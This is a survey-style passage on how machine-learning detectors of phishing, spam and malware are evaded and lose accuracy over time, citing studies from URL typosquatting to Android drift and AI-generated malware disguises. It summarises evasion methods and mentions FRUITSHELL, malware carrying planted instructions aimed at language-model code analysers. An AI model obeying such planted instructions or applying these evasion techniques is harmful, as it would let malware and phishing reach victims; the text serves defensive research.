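Some detectors check only the address because this is quick. In *An Evasion Attack against ML-based Phishing URL Detectors*, Sabir, Babar and Gaire (2020) rebuilt 41 such detectors and trained them on 193,386 addresses, half of them phishing. Thirty-five were conventional models that used either hand-picked properties, such as the number of digits, or counts of words and character sequences. The other six were neural networks that learned their own features. Before the attack, average accuracy was 95% for the conventional models and 98% for the neural networks.

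Sabir and colleagues tested phishing detectors with an attack that used no information about any detector. A program generated close variants of genuine web addresses from companies that phishers often imitate, and kept only those that someone could still register. When given 30,000 of these, the conventional models accepted an average of 67% as legitimate and the neural networks 68%, so learning features from the raw address gave no advantage here. Small changes to the spelling of a company's name worked best, with a median success rate of 97%.

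For companies that phishers imitate less often, the average success rate rose to 85%. The training data contained many phishing addresses that mentioned brands like Netflix and PayPal, so the detectors had learned to treat those names as suspicious, a problem *Know Your Phish* had warned about. They caught some of the fake Netflix addresses because the addresses contained the brand name. All of the detectors also flagged the address of Netflix's genuine login page, and one of the neural networks flagged half of a sample of 400 genuine addresses from popular targets.

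Sabir and colleagues then tried adversarial training, the usual defence. They added the generated addresses to the training data, labelled as phishing, and retrained 36 of the detectors. When tested on new addresses imitating the less popular companies, 31 of the 36 improved, but the attack still succeeded 80% of the time on average. The detectors had learned from imitations of famous brands, which helped little with companies that were not in the training data.

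The attack looks fast and cheap, since each address took 23 milliseconds to generate and the median price of registering one was $11.99 a year. But nobody put a phishing page at any of these addresses or tested whether people would trust them, and a misspelling that gets past a detector might also put off the victim. A detector that checks more than the address would also have other evidence, such as how recently the domain was registered. Sabir and colleagues also reported that Google Safe Browsing, which warns users about dangerous sites, flagged only 2 of 20,000 generated names, but this is weak evidence of a failure because there were no phishing pages to find.

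### Searching with the detector's help

An attacker who can query a detector can use its responses to guide the attack. In *Automatically Evading Classifiers* (Xu, Qi and Evans, 2016), a program made random changes to a malicious PDF to find a version that the detector labelled benign but that kept its malicious behaviour. Xu and colleagues tested this attack on PDFrate and another PDF malware detector, Hidost. For each detector, they found evasive versions of all 500 malicious files they started with.

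This is much stronger evidence than an edited feature table, because the search had to produce actual files that still did harm. Xu and colleagues said it raised serious doubt about detectors that rely on "superficial features", which are associated with malware but not necessary to it. A year later, Tong and colleagues found that few of the features in such detectors are conserved, so a long search can change many of them without disabling the malware.

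The search relied on the detectors' numerical scores, so a defender might hope to stop it by giving out only verdicts. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) describes an attack that doesn't need the scores, tested on the same 500 files and the same two detectors. The attacker repeatedly changes a file at random and counts how many steps it takes before the detector stops flagging it, and how many before it stops being malicious. The attacker uses these counts in place of scores, favoring files that get past the detector well before they stop being malicious.

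Some malware detectors can resist a search like this. Tong and colleagues' retrained PDF detector withstood most such attacks, and MalSets withstood all the added-material attacks tried on it.

### Public competitions

Researchers who attack a detector they built themselves may unintentionally choose an easy target. The Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition (MLSEC) avoided this by having outsiders attack detectors supplied by a company. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) describes the first phishing round, in which contestants received 10 artificial phishing pages and had to get each one past 7 models that scored its HTML. The altered page had to look identical to the original in a browser, and the model's estimated probability of phishing had to drop below 10%.

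Nine people or teams took part over six weeks, and four evaded every model with every page. The winners, a team from the security company Kaspersky, made 320 queries, 70 of which were required for the final submission. The organisers had used about 5,000 in their own trial, even though their testers knew something about how the models worked. The winners' result fits Lowd and Meek's expectation that an attacker who knows the subject needs far fewer queries than an automated search. Understanding also mattered more than persistence, since the last-place contestant made 110,222 queries and scored 3 points out of 70.

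The organisers tried to make each model harder to evade than the one before by limiting how much extreme values of certain features could sway it. This made no difference to the leading teams, who found disguises that worked on all the pages and models at once. They exploited differences between the HTML the models read and the page the browser displayed. Like the PDF attack that rewrote key names in an equivalent notation, this left the phishing page intact and changed only what the detector measured.

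In the 2022 round the organisers removed all limits on queries. Contestants in the phishing track sent 78,214, and the winner was not the one who sent the most, according to CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2022* (2022). Yuan and colleagues tried their blind attack on that year's eight models. Adding invisible links lowered the models' confidence that the pages were phishing by only 3.4% on average, though two models' confidence in one page fell from 0.90 to 0.43. The large block of invisible content cut two models' average confidence from about 0.9 to 0.02 but had almost no effect on four others, so a phisher who doesn't know which detector the victims have can't rely on such a trick.

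The competition differed greatly from real phishing. The models checked only HTML, so contestants could ignore the page's address and the age of its domain. The organisers also didn't report how many legitimate pages their models would have flagged at the 10% threshold. Most importantly, a successful evasion was worth one point, which doesn't measure how much a phisher would earn from it before the page was blocklisted. On the other hand, one team's six weeks of work could be reused on thousands of pages if the disguise also worked against detectors in use and nobody noticed.

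### What designers test before they publish

Most designers of phishing detectors don't run tests like these. *SoK*, by Alam, Rahman and colleagues, reviewed 55 studies from 2010 to 2025 that each proposed a machine-learning phishing detector. Its review method, PHILTER, rates each study as high, medium or low on seven requirements. Two language models proposed ratings with supporting quotations, and two experts checked them all against the papers. No study was rated high on all seven requirements.

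One requirement that Alam and colleagues rated was resistance to active attacks, meaning deliberate attempts to evade the detector. A low rating means the study reported no such test, so it doesn't show that the detector is vulnerable. Of the 55 studies, 30 rated low, 20 had tested some of the relevant attacks, and 5 had tested a diverse set. Of the 35 detectors classed as feature-based, a group that includes both learned and hand-engineered features, 26 rated low and 2 rated high.

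The review also found problems with the accuracy figures that designers report for detectors that are not under attack. About three-quarters of the studies took their legitimate test pages only from popular sites. They left out obscure sites like the bakery's and honest pages that display another company's logo or login button, which are the pages most likely to cause false alarms. Nearly half had neither designed for changes in phishing over time nor tested on pages newer than their training data. When an attack study measures lost accuracy from such a figure, its starting point may be higher than the detector ever achieved in use.

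Testing has improved somewhat. No study from before 2022 rated high on active attacks, but of the six from 2025, one rated high, three medium and two low. The review covers only published detectors, so it can't show what security companies test privately. It also left out papers that attack existing detectors without proposing a new one.

Designers of detectors that compare a page with known legitimate sites, often by its appearance, have been more careful to test for evasion. In the review, 6 of the 7 such detectors had been tested against at least some evasion attempts, compared with 9 of the 35 feature-based detectors. The two approaches are therefore hard to compare using published results, because most of the feature-based detectors have no results under attack.

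## Do real attackers adapt to known features?

Researchers can evade many feature-based detectors in the laboratory, but criminals may not bother. To adapt, they have to notice that a detector is costing them money, work out which features it measures, and change those features without losing victims. If they earn enough from people with poor filters, even a feature that is easy to evade could keep working for years.

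### Telling adaptation from ordinary change

Suppose the share of phishing pages on young domains falls from 90% to 60% over ten months, either because phishers are reacting to detectors or because free website builders save them money. Four observations would point to a reaction:

- The fall begins soon after such a detector comes into use, and not before.
- Features that detectors measure change, while similar ones that they ignore stay the same.
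- Honest sites don't show the same change over the same period.
- The change costs phishers something and gains them nothing except evasion.

Analysts tend to write a rule when a trick is common. If the trick's popularity rises and falls for unrelated reasons, a rule written when the trick is most popular will match less spam later, even if no spammer knows about the rule. Excluding this explanation would require comparing such tricks with others that were equally popular but that no filter tested for.

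A change that has no use except to evade detection is much harder to attribute to another motive. But a few examples don't show how many attackers make such changes.

### Words, images and specks

Email has the longest record of attackers adapting to known features. Spammers began disguising words in 2002 to defeat Bayesian filters such as naive Bayes, according to Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010), *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*. SpamAssassin added a rule that looked for misspellings of "Viagra".

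Other spammers reacted to filters by padding their messages with harmless words, but this rarely works unless they know which words the filter associates with legitimate mail. When the programmer John Graham-Cumming tried random padding on a Bayesian filter in 2004, only 0.04% of the padded messages got through. He could find effective words if he learned which messages had arrived, but that took 10,000 messages to one person.

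Some spammers replaced text with images. *The game goes on* (2006), a conference talk by two analysts at the security company Sophos, described spam that put the entire message in an attached image and randomised it. A filter can try to read such an image with optical character recognition (OCR), which turns pictures of letters into text. eWeek's *The Spammers Strike Back* explained how random dark clumps, specks and colour changes interfere with OCR, although people can still read the words.

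An advertiser might use pictures because they look appealing, but specks make an advertisement look worse and only help it get past a filter that reads images. Graham-Cumming also kept a catalogue of tricks found in real spam, sorted by method and technology, which Shostack + Friends Blog (2010) recommended as a source of data on the spam arms race. Such a catalogue can show that spammers used a trick, but not how much spam used it or whether spammers dropped it when filters began to detect it.

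### Spam tricks before and after a rule

In 2006, Pu and Webb ran a large archive of spam through SpamAssassin's tests and tracked how often each test matched from month to month. They called a test extinct if its matches fell to zero or nearly zero, and co-existing if it kept matching to the end of the period. Irwin and Friedman report in *Spam Construction Trends* that 236 of the 495 tests went extinct, 64 co-existed, and the other 195 fluctuated or showed mixed trends.

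The original study's totals don't establish that spammers abandoned nearly half of their tricks because filters had learned them, since the totals don't account for when each rule came out. Irwin and Friedman repeated the study on 169,274 emails from 2003 to 2007 and classed 51% of the tests as extinct and 31% as co-existing. Their totals don't account for release dates either, and their formula also counted a test as extinct if it had hardly ever matched anything.

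Guerra and colleagues added the dates. They took 2.2 million messages that spam traps had collected between 1998 and 2010, and ran them through six versions of SpamAssassin that came out between 2002 and 2009. For each rule, they compared the share of spam it matched before and after the version that introduced it. Most tricks became rarer, but some became more common:

| What the rule looks for | Rule introduced | Share of spam before | Share of spam after |
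|---|---|---|---|
| Message ID badly forged in Outlook's format | 2003 | 23% | 1% |
| Sender's address ending in numbers | 2002 | 19% | 6% |
| Subject line all in capitals | 2002 | 13% | 1% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 2003 | 1% | 5% |
| Sending computer identifying itself by a string of numbers | 2007 | 2% | 9% |
| Sender's name mentioning drugs | 2009 | 1% | 8% |

Part of this pattern fits the idea that attackers change what is easy to change. Spammers gain nothing from a badly forged message ID and little from capitals, but those selling pills have a reason to keep mentioning drugs. Computers that identified themselves by numbers probably became more common because spammers were sending more of their email from hijacked home computers. But illegal characters in subject lines also became more common, even though they look easy to remove.

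Guerra and colleagues found that each version's new rules matched the most spam around the year of its release and less afterwards, except for the newest version. They took this as a sign that spammers notice when filters detect their tactics. However, rules written for 2004 spam should fit that year's spam best whether or not spammers react.

In one case, spammers began using a trick less before the release of the filter rules cited to explain its decline. They increasingly used HTML code to disguise their text in 2003, but this began to decline at the end of that year. Pu and Webb attributed the decline to filters, and Guerra and colleagues thought the dates agreed because SpamAssassin's rules against the trick first appeared in its 2004 version. Other filters may have caught the trick earlier.

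Many spammers didn't react to being caught. Guerra and colleagues sorted the messages by which versions of SpamAssassin detected them. One group, 36% of the total, got past most of the older versions, but the 2007 and 2009 versions caught at least 99% of it. This group still made up almost half of all spam at the end of the period. They suggested that spammers who stick to old techniques may depend on old bulk-mailing software or still believe the techniques work.

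In *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (jmason.ie, 2005), a SpamAssassin developer tracked a single rule and reached a similar conclusion. The rule looked for an unusual format in the line that separates the parts of an email. It matched 17% of the project's spam and no legitimate email. The developers added it to their public code in May 2004 and released it to users that September. The rule should have started catching less spam in May if spammers were reading the code, or in September if they were testing against the released filter.

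The rule's effectiveness held roughly steady until September and then declined very slowly. In May 2005 it was still catching a good portion of spam. The developer chose this rule to show that some successful rules last, so it isn't typical. Still, it shows that a public, easily changed feature can keep working for at least a year.

The developer offered two guesses about why. SpamAssassin may not have been worth evading because AOL's filters protected far more potential victims. Many spammers may also have been using pirated copies of bulk-mailing programs, which they couldn't update. If so, a program's author could easily have changed the feature, but these spammers wouldn't have received the change.

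### Bought followers on Twitter

Yang, Harkreader and Gu (2011), in *Die Free or Live Hard?*, looked for adaptation among Twitter spammers. They collected about 486,000 accounts and 14 million tweets, and identified 2,060 spammers. More than a tenth of the tweets collected from each spammer linked to phishing or malware. They then rebuilt three published detectors, the best of which caught 73% of the spammers and the worst 51%, and examined the spammers that each one missed.

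The detectors relied on features such as the number of followers, the ratio of accounts followed to followers, and how similar an account's tweets were to one another. Spammers could alter all of these:

- They could buy followers for between half a cent and five cents each, so 1,000 followers cost between $4.90 and $49.
- They could mix harmless tweets with harmful ones. One account posted famous quotations between its links to phishing sites.
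- They could reword the same message many times, and free tools automated this.

The spammers that the detectors missed had follower counts closer to those of accounts in general than to those of other spammers. Yang and colleagues concluded that many spammers were making themselves look legitimate. But the same pattern would appear without any adaptation, because a detector that treats a small number of followers as suspicious will tend to miss spammers with many followers, however they got them. The data also come from one period, so they can't show that spammers changed after anyone published a detector.

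The market for followers is better evidence, because people paid to raise their follower counts, though evasion isn't the only reason to do so. A large following makes an account look trustworthy to its victims. Twitter also had a published rule that an account could follow more than 2,000 others only if it had enough followers itself, so spammers who wanted to reach more people had to satisfy that rule even without a detector. Rewording tweets is easier to explain as evasion, since a spammer gains little else from it.

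Yang and colleagues responded with ten new hand-engineered features and reported a detection rate of 85%, with fewer false positives than the older detectors. Some of the new features depend on other people's behaviour. One is the clustering coefficient, which measures how closely an account's neighbours are connected to each other. A spammer who buys followers can't easily make those strangers befriend one another. If an account has K neighbours with e links between them, the coefficient is 2e / (K(K − 1)). Ten friends and colleagues with 18 links among them give a value of 0.4, while ten strangers with a single link give about 0.02.

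*Empirical Evaluation and New Design for Fighting Evolving Twitter Spammers* (Yang, Harkreader and Gu, 2013) rated features by what a spammer would pay to evade them minus what the spammer would earn. Follower counts and tweet similarity rated low, while account age and the clustering coefficient rated high. These ratings predict which features spammers will not try to evade, but testing that prediction would require data from later years.

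### What changed in Android malware

In *Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) investigated which features made a detector of malicious Android apps lose accuracy. The detector was Drebin, the linear one that Demontis and colleagues had tried to strengthen. Angioni's team used 116,993 legitimate and 12,735 malicious apps from 2014 to 2016. They trained Drebin on the 2014 apps and tested it on the apps from each later month.

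Drebin's average score for legitimate apps stayed almost constant. Its average score for malware fell steadily, and after ten months it crossed the threshold, so the average malicious app now looked legitimate. To find the cause, Angioni and colleagues calculated a number for each feature j, which they called its temporal stability:

δ_j = w_j × m_j

Here w_j is the weight Drebin gives the feature, which is positive if the feature suggests malware. The slope m_j is the monthly change in the share of malware with that feature, estimated by fitting a straight line. Because Drebin's score is a sum, adding up δ_j for all features gives the approximate monthly change in the average malware score.

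In the phishing example, the share of phishing pages with a young domain fell by 3 percentage points a month. The toy detector adds 2 points for a young domain, so this change alone lowers the average phishing score by 2 × 0.03 = 0.06 points a month.

A feature can lower the malware score in two ways. It can suggest a legitimate app and become more common in malware, or suggest malware and become rarer. Angioni and colleagues found that roughly 100 of Drebin's 465,608 features caused most of the decline. Some of the largest contributions were:

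| Feature | Drebin's weight | Monthly change in share of malware, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the address of Google's home page | −0.44 | +4.9 |
| Handles requests to view content | −0.46 | +2.2 |
| Shows full-screen advertisements from RevMob | −0.35 | +1.8 |
| Contains addresses of embedded YouTube videos | −0.26 | +1.7 |
| Reacts when another app is installed | +0.70 | −3.2 |
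| Reacts when the user unlocks the phone | +0.80 | −2.6 |
| Uses the DES cipher | +0.49 | −1.8 |
| Creates home-screen shortcuts | +0.75 | −1.7 |

Several Facebook addresses and a link to Android's app store also became more common in malware, while a permission to mount storage and a request for wifi connection details became less common.

Angioni and colleagues took this to mean that malware authors were adding signs of legitimate apps and removing signs of malware. They thought, for example, that some malware authors had moved away from using DES to hide their code because it made the malware easier for analysts to spot.

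The calculation used only the 2014 apps. When Angioni and colleagues retrained Drebin with limits on the weights of the 100 worst features, the new version lost accuracy more slowly over the following two years. This is some evidence that these features contributed to the decline, but it doesn't show why they changed.

Malware authors often hide their code in copies of popular apps, and a copy of a game that plays YouTube videos will contain YouTube's address whether or not its author knows about Drebin. DES was also an outdated cipher by then, so malware authors had a reason to drop it even if they weren't trying to evade detection. Components with "feiwo" in their names are particularly hard to interpret. They seem to come from an advertising library, and they appear among both the growing and the disappearing features. The library's makers may have renamed their components to escape detection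 or released a new version.

The flat average score for legitimate apps rules out a general change that made Drebin score every app as safer, but it doesn't rule out changes in individual features. For example, YouTube addresses might have become more common in legitimate apps too, while other changes offset the effect on the average. The calculation measured slopes only for malware, so it would not have shown this. Angioni and colleagues acknowledged that they needed more evidence about why these features were linked to the decline.

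### How the studies compare

| Evidence | Did the change follow the detector? | Did benign items stay the same? | Was the change useless except for evasion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specks in image spam (eWeek) | Plausibly, but without measurements | Not tested | Yes |
| Tricks before and after SpamAssassin's rules (Guerra and colleagues) | Often, but analysts write rules for tricks that are already common | Not tested | For some tricks |
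| One SpamAssassin rule (jmason.ie) | Only slowly | Not tested | Unclear |
| Twitter accounts (Yang and colleagues) | Not tested | Not tested | For reworded tweets, mostly |
| Android apps (Angioni and colleagues) | Not tested | On average | Unclear |

None of these studies compared features that detectors measured with similar features that they ignored. In the SpamAssassin archive, tricks that had no rule yet could almost serve as the ignored group, but they aren't a fair control because those that later got a rule had usually become popular first.

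Some attackers clearly adapt, because speckled text and reworded tweets make little sense otherwise. It is much less certain how many do. The SpamAssassin data come closest to measuring this, and they suggest that a large share of spammers kept using tricks that filters already caught. Adaptation may also depend on the detector. Spammers had good reason to study AOL's filters, but Drebin was a research project, so a malware author in 2015 had little reason to study it.

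### Disguises written by AI

Language models can now rewrite code or text in seconds, which could save attackers much of the work of adapting. Microsoft's *AI vs AI* (2025) describes a phishing campaign that the company blocked in August 2025. The email carried a file that looked like a PDF but was an SVG, an image format that can contain code. The attackers hid the file's harmful instructions in a long string of words such as "revenue" and "shares", and added an invisible business chart.

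An invisible chart is useful to an attacker only as a disguise, so this is strong evidence that the attackers expected someone or something to inspect the file. The evidence that AI wrote the file is weaker. Microsoft asked its own AI tool, Security Copilot, which identified wordy names, generic comments and an overly elaborate structure as signs of AI writing.

The disguise didn't work because Microsoft's filter detected signals that rewriting the code couldn't change, such as a redirect to a domain already linked to phishing. It also detected that the email was addressed to its own sender, with the real recipients hidden. This is a common way to get past simple filters, and it had become a warning sign itself. In the toy detector, AI may lower the price of changing a page's code to almost zero, but the price of an old domain would still be 20.

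*GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025), a report by Google's threat intelligence group, described PROMPTFLUX, a malicious program designed to use Google's Gemini model to generate new code that antivirus software wouldn't recognise. One version requested a complete rewrite every hour. Google judged PROMPTFLUX to be at the development or testing stage, with some features switched off and no ability to break into a victim's device. But it relied on Gemini 1.5 Flash, and models have improved greatly since, so its limits in 2025 are a poor guide to what attackers can do now.

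The same report listed FRUITSHELL, which attackers had already used in real operations. It contains written instructions meant to get it past security systems that use language models to analyse code. These instructions would be pointless if no detector used language models, so FRUITSHELL is one of the clearest cases of attackers adapting to a particular kind of detector, in this case one that uses learned features.

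By May 2026, attackers were also using AI-written code to disguise malware in real attacks. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described two malware families, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, that attackers with suspected links to Russia had used against Ukrainian organisations. Both contained large amounts of harmless code, written by a language model, to hide what the programs did. LONGSTREAM, for example, checked the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times. In CANFAIL, the model's comments labelled some blocks of code as unused, which could help an analyst recognise them as decoys.

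The phishing campaign and the Ukrainian cases go beyond trials, but neither came with figures for the hours or money saved, or for how many more attacks got past detectors. In February 2026, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported "productivity gains" in malware development. The May edition said that AI had sped up the development of malware that changes its own form, but called AI-assisted disguise "often experimental".

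*AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, September 2026) reported that criminals and state-backed groups were increasingly using AI to automate and expand their attacks. Two months later, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* described a shift to autonomous attacks, while also promoting the company's own AI defences. Automation probably lowers the cost of each attempt, and an attacker who can make many cheap attempts may profit even if a detector stops nearly all of them. Attacks could therefore increase without detectors becoming easier to evade.

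## How fast do feature-based detectors lose accuracy?

A detector trained on last year's malware has to label this year's, whether or not anyone has tried to evade it. Researchers can measure how much accuracy it loses by training it on older samples and testing it on newer ones. Many malware studies instead mixed samples from all dates in both training and testing, which hides the loss.

### Why random splits hide the decline

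The usual mixed test is ten-fold cross-validation. Researchers shuffle their items, divide them into ten parts, train a detector on nine and test it on the tenth, then repeat this until every part has been tested. If criminals use a new phishing kit to put up 100 nearly identical pages, a random split puts about 90 of them in the training data, so the detector easily recognises the other 10. In real use, the detector would have seen none of these pages when the first one went up.

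Malware has the same problem because it comes in families of closely related programs. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) measured the effect on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, the same collection Angioni and colleagues later used. They tested Drebin and MaMaDroid, two detectors with hand-engineered features. MaMaDroid models how the functions in an app call one another.

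The score they used, F1, combines the detection rate R with the precision P, which is the share of a detector's warnings that are correct:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

A perfect detector scores 1. The results depended heavily on how Pendlebury and colleagues chose the apps and on how many were malicious:

| Order of the data | Share of malware in training and testing | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
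| Random split | 10% | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Random split | 90% | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015–16 | 10% | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015–16 | 90% | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The last row is weak evidence that the detectors barely declined, because the score depends partly on the share of test apps that are malicious. A detector that flags every app scores 0.95 if 90% of the apps are malicious, but only 0.18 if 10% are. MaMaDroid's designers had reported scores of up to 0.99 from a test in which 86% of the apps were malicious.

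Pendlebury and colleagues proposed three rules for a fair test:

- Every training item must be older than every test item.
- The malicious and benign items in each test period must come from the same dates. Otherwise, a detector can score well by telling old apps from new ones, for example by noticing system functions that didn't exist when the malware was written.
- The share of malware in the test must match the share in real use, which they estimated at about 10% for Android.

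### Area under time

To summarise a detector's performance over many months, Pendlebury and colleagues defined the area under time (AUT). It averages the scores of each pair of neighbouring periods, then takes the mean of those averages:

AUT = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σ (f(k) + f(k+1)) / 2, for k = 1 to N − 1

Here f(k) is the score in period k, usually F1, and N is the number of periods. Suppose the toy detector's F1 over four months is 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4. The averages of neighbouring months are 0.85, 0.65 and 0.45, and the AUT is their mean, 0.65. A detector that scored 0.65 every month would have the same AUT. AUT therefore measures how well a detector did across all the periods, but not how fast it declined.

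Over the 24 test months, the AUT was 0.58 for Drebin, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for a deep neural network. The network used the same hand-engineered features as Drebin and learned only how to combine them, so its higher AUT doesn't show that learned features hold up better. Drebin did better than the network in the first few months. Pendlebury and colleagues suggested that linear detectors like Drebin may lose accuracy faster because they rely too much on a few features. Demontis and colleagues had tried to fix this weakness by evening out the weights.

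The network's advantage disappeared in a longer test. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in an extended version of *TESSERACT*, used 259,230 apps and followed both detectors for four years after training them on apps from 2014. The AUT for each year was:

| Detector | Random split (F1) | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Neural network with Drebin's features | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

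Over the full four years, Drebin's AUT was 0.50 and the network's was 0.49, so Kan and colleagues no longer considered deep learning more durable in general.

The decline was also uneven. Drebin's AUT stayed at about 0.75 for the first nine months, then fell to 0.50 by early 2016 and 0.31 by early 2017. It rose to 0.55 in the third quarter of 2018, then fell to 0.14 in the fourth. Nobody had retrained the detector, so these swings came from changes in the apps. Precision held steady for the first two years, so the early losses were mostly missed malware, not extra false alarms.

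### The speed depends on the data

Windows and PDF malware seem to change more slowly than Android malware. Kan and colleagues trained a detector on Windows programs from early 2017 and tested it on programs from the next 21 months, where it reached an AUT of 0.80. Its score dropped at the start of 2018, but the dataset's creators had deliberately included harder malware from that year, so the drop doesn't show how fast malware was changing. A detector of malicious PDFs reached an AUT of 0.97 over ten weeks in 2012, which may be too short a period to show much drift. It used the features of Hidost, one of the detectors Xu and colleagues had attacked. Kan and colleagues suggested that Windows and the PDF format change more slowly than Android.

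*PhishingHook* (2025) reports a similarly slow decline for detectors of phishing smart contracts, which are programs on the Ethereum blockchain. Three detectors trained on contracts from late 2023 and January 2024 had AUTs between 0.79 and 0.89 over the next nine months. Drebin also held steady for nine months before its steep fall, so these results don't show that the detectors would stay accurate for years.

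The measured decline depends on how researchers collect the samples, even for one platform over the same years. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) ran five detectors on two collections of Android apps from 2014 to 2018, APIGraph and Transcendent. Both collections followed the three rules, but all five detectors scored consistently higher on APIGraph. Transcendent has the same size and dates as the collection that Kan and colleagues used.

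Chow and colleagues found several possible reasons. APIGraph counts an app as malware only if at least 15 antivirus programs flag it, while Transcendent requires 4, so Transcendent's malware may be harder to detect. New malware families steadily replaced old ones in Transcendent, but APIGraph showed no clear trend. Transcendent's dates are also unreliable because they come from each app's code file, where attackers can easily change them.

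Old malware also resurfaces. Chow and colleagues rebuilt the Transcendent collection twice, once from apps available in 2019 and once from apps available in 2025. In the 2025 version, more of the malware dated 2017 and 2018 belonged to families already known in 2014. A detector would therefore seem to lose accuracy more slowly on the 2025 version, although both versions cover the same years.

### What retraining restores

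A falling score doesn't necessarily mean that defenders need new features. *MADCAT* (Roh, Kaya and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues that distinguished feature-space drift, in which new features appear, from data-space drift, in which existing features become more or less common. *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025) reports that Chen's team found data-space drift consistently more damaging.

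Kan and colleagues' results fit this finding. Each month, they added that month's apps to the training data with correct labels and retrained both detectors. Over four years, this raised Drebin's AUT from 0.50 to 0.79 and the network's from 0.49 to 0.82, close to their scores on the random split. Both detectors used only the 10,000 features that had mattered most for the 2014 apps, so those features were still informative four years later. These results are a best case, since few defenders could label every new app.

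The feature set still made some difference. *Fast & Furious* (2022) reports that updating both the classifier and the feature extractor, which turns an app into measurements, worked better than existing methods.

A detector may also be able to adapt without people labelling new items. Roh and colleagues trained a detector on hand-engineered features of apps from 2012 to 2014, then adapted it to later apps by training it to fill in features they had hidden. Its F1 stayed roughly constant through 2018, while a fixed detector's F1 gradually fell. However, they used the true labels to balance the malicious and harmless apps. When they used a model's predicted labels instead, the detector did slightly worse but still better than the fixed one.

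### Drift and deliberate evasion

Pendlebury and colleagues described attacks on machine-learning models as an "artificially induced worst-case concept drift scenario". If so, training a detector to handle drift might also help it resist attacks, and training it to resist attacks might help it handle drift. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *REPLICANT*.

The dataset contained 224,965 Android apps that appeared on Google Play between 2021 and 2024, a tenth of them malicious. The seven detectors were Drebin's linear model, the evenly weighted version of it from Demontis and colleagues, a random forest and four neural networks. Their inputs came from three lists of features extracted from an app's code and settings. The shortest list had 379 features and the longest had 11,912.

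REPLICANT is an attack program that learns by trial and error which pieces of harmless code to add to a malicious app, and when to submit the result to a detector. It trains on a substitute detector, then attacks the target, which returns only verdicts. With up to 20 submissions per app, it got an average of 79% of the malware past the detectors across 1,764 combinations of substitute and target, compared with 65% for the best earlier attack. When the substitute was of the same type as the target and used the same features, REPLICANT succeeded 97% of the time and needed an average of 3.6 submissions. Lowd and Meek's attacker typically needed thousands of queries, but had no substitute to train on.

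McFadden and colleagues calculated how each piece of code would change an app's features instead of building and running every altered app. The pieces came from real apps, so their method is more realistic than editing features freely, but it doesn't prove that every altered app would work.

The detectors lost much of their accuracy even without an attack. Their average F1 was 0.80 in the first month, but their average AUT over three years was 0.27, ranging from 0.24 for the random forest to 0.36 for one of the neural networks. Drebin scored 0.50 in the older test, but part of that gap may come from labeling, because the new collection counted an app as malware if as few as two antivirus programs flagged it. Raising that threshold to four cut the share of 2022 malware that the detectors missed from 64% to 47%.

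To separate the two problems, McFadden and colleagues compared five ways of maintaining the detectors, using attackers that kept the strategies they had learned in the training period:

| Maintenance | AUT without attacks | Success of attacker with full knowledge | Success of attacker who sees only verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Monthly retraining on new apps | 0.50 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
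| Training on attacks | 0.30 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Training on attacks, then monthly retraining on new apps | 0.48 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Training on attacks, then monthly retraining on new apps and new attacks | 0.49 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

The monthly retraining used 400 newly labelled apps, chosen because the detector was least certain about them. It nearly doubled the AUT but barely reduced the success of the attacks. Training on attacks worked like Tong and colleagues' retraining, with 15 rounds and a new attacker in each. This stopped almost all the attacks but raised the AUT only from 0.27 to 0.30.

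McFadden and colleagues concluded that resistance to drift and resistance to evasion are "largely orthogonal", so improving one does little for the other. The older PDF results suggest the same. Hidost's features lost little accuracy over ten weeks, but Xu and colleagues' search evaded Hidost every time.

Ageing and evasion overlap somewhat, though. Training on attacks raised the random forest's AUT from 0.24 to 0.32, but three of the other detectors did slightly worse. Ageing also seems to make evasion easier. REPLICANT evaded detection with 70% of malware from the year of the detector's training data and 95% of malware from three years later, even though McFadden and colleagues used only malware that the detectors caught before it was altered.

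The near-zero success rates in the table overstate how robust the detectors are, because the attackers didn't learn anything new. An attacker with full access to the hardened detectors succeeded about 10% of the time. In another test, the defenders trained a detector against attacks that used half of the available pieces of code. When the attacker used all of the pieces, its success rate rose to 91%. Training on attacks seems to protect a detector mainly against changes the defender already knows about.

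### Attacking detectors that adapt to drift

A detector designed to keep up with new malware can still be easy to evade. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) attacked AdvDA, which detects malicious Windows programs by converting each file to an image and classifying the image. Its features are therefore learned and visual rather than hand-engineered. Each month, the researchers updated AdvDA with 500 recent labelled files, training it to represent old and new files in similar ways. Between 27% and 50% of the malware families in each month's data were not in the previous month's.

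An attacker who knew the whole model and could make small changes to the image's pixels always succeeded, but the altered image may not correspond to any working program. Li and colleagues ran a more realistic attack that rewrote parts of the program without changing what it did, using only the detector's scores as a guide. It succeeded about 13% of the time. They tried it only on malware that all nine versions of the detector in their study had caught, so the figure leaves out borderline cases that might have been easier to disguise.

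Training the detector on pixel attacks cut their success rate to 3.2%, but an attacker who made larger pixel changes than the defender had trained for still succeeded 76% of the time. Training on rewritten programs cut the realistic attack's success rate to 5.1%. Neither kind of training helped against the other attack.

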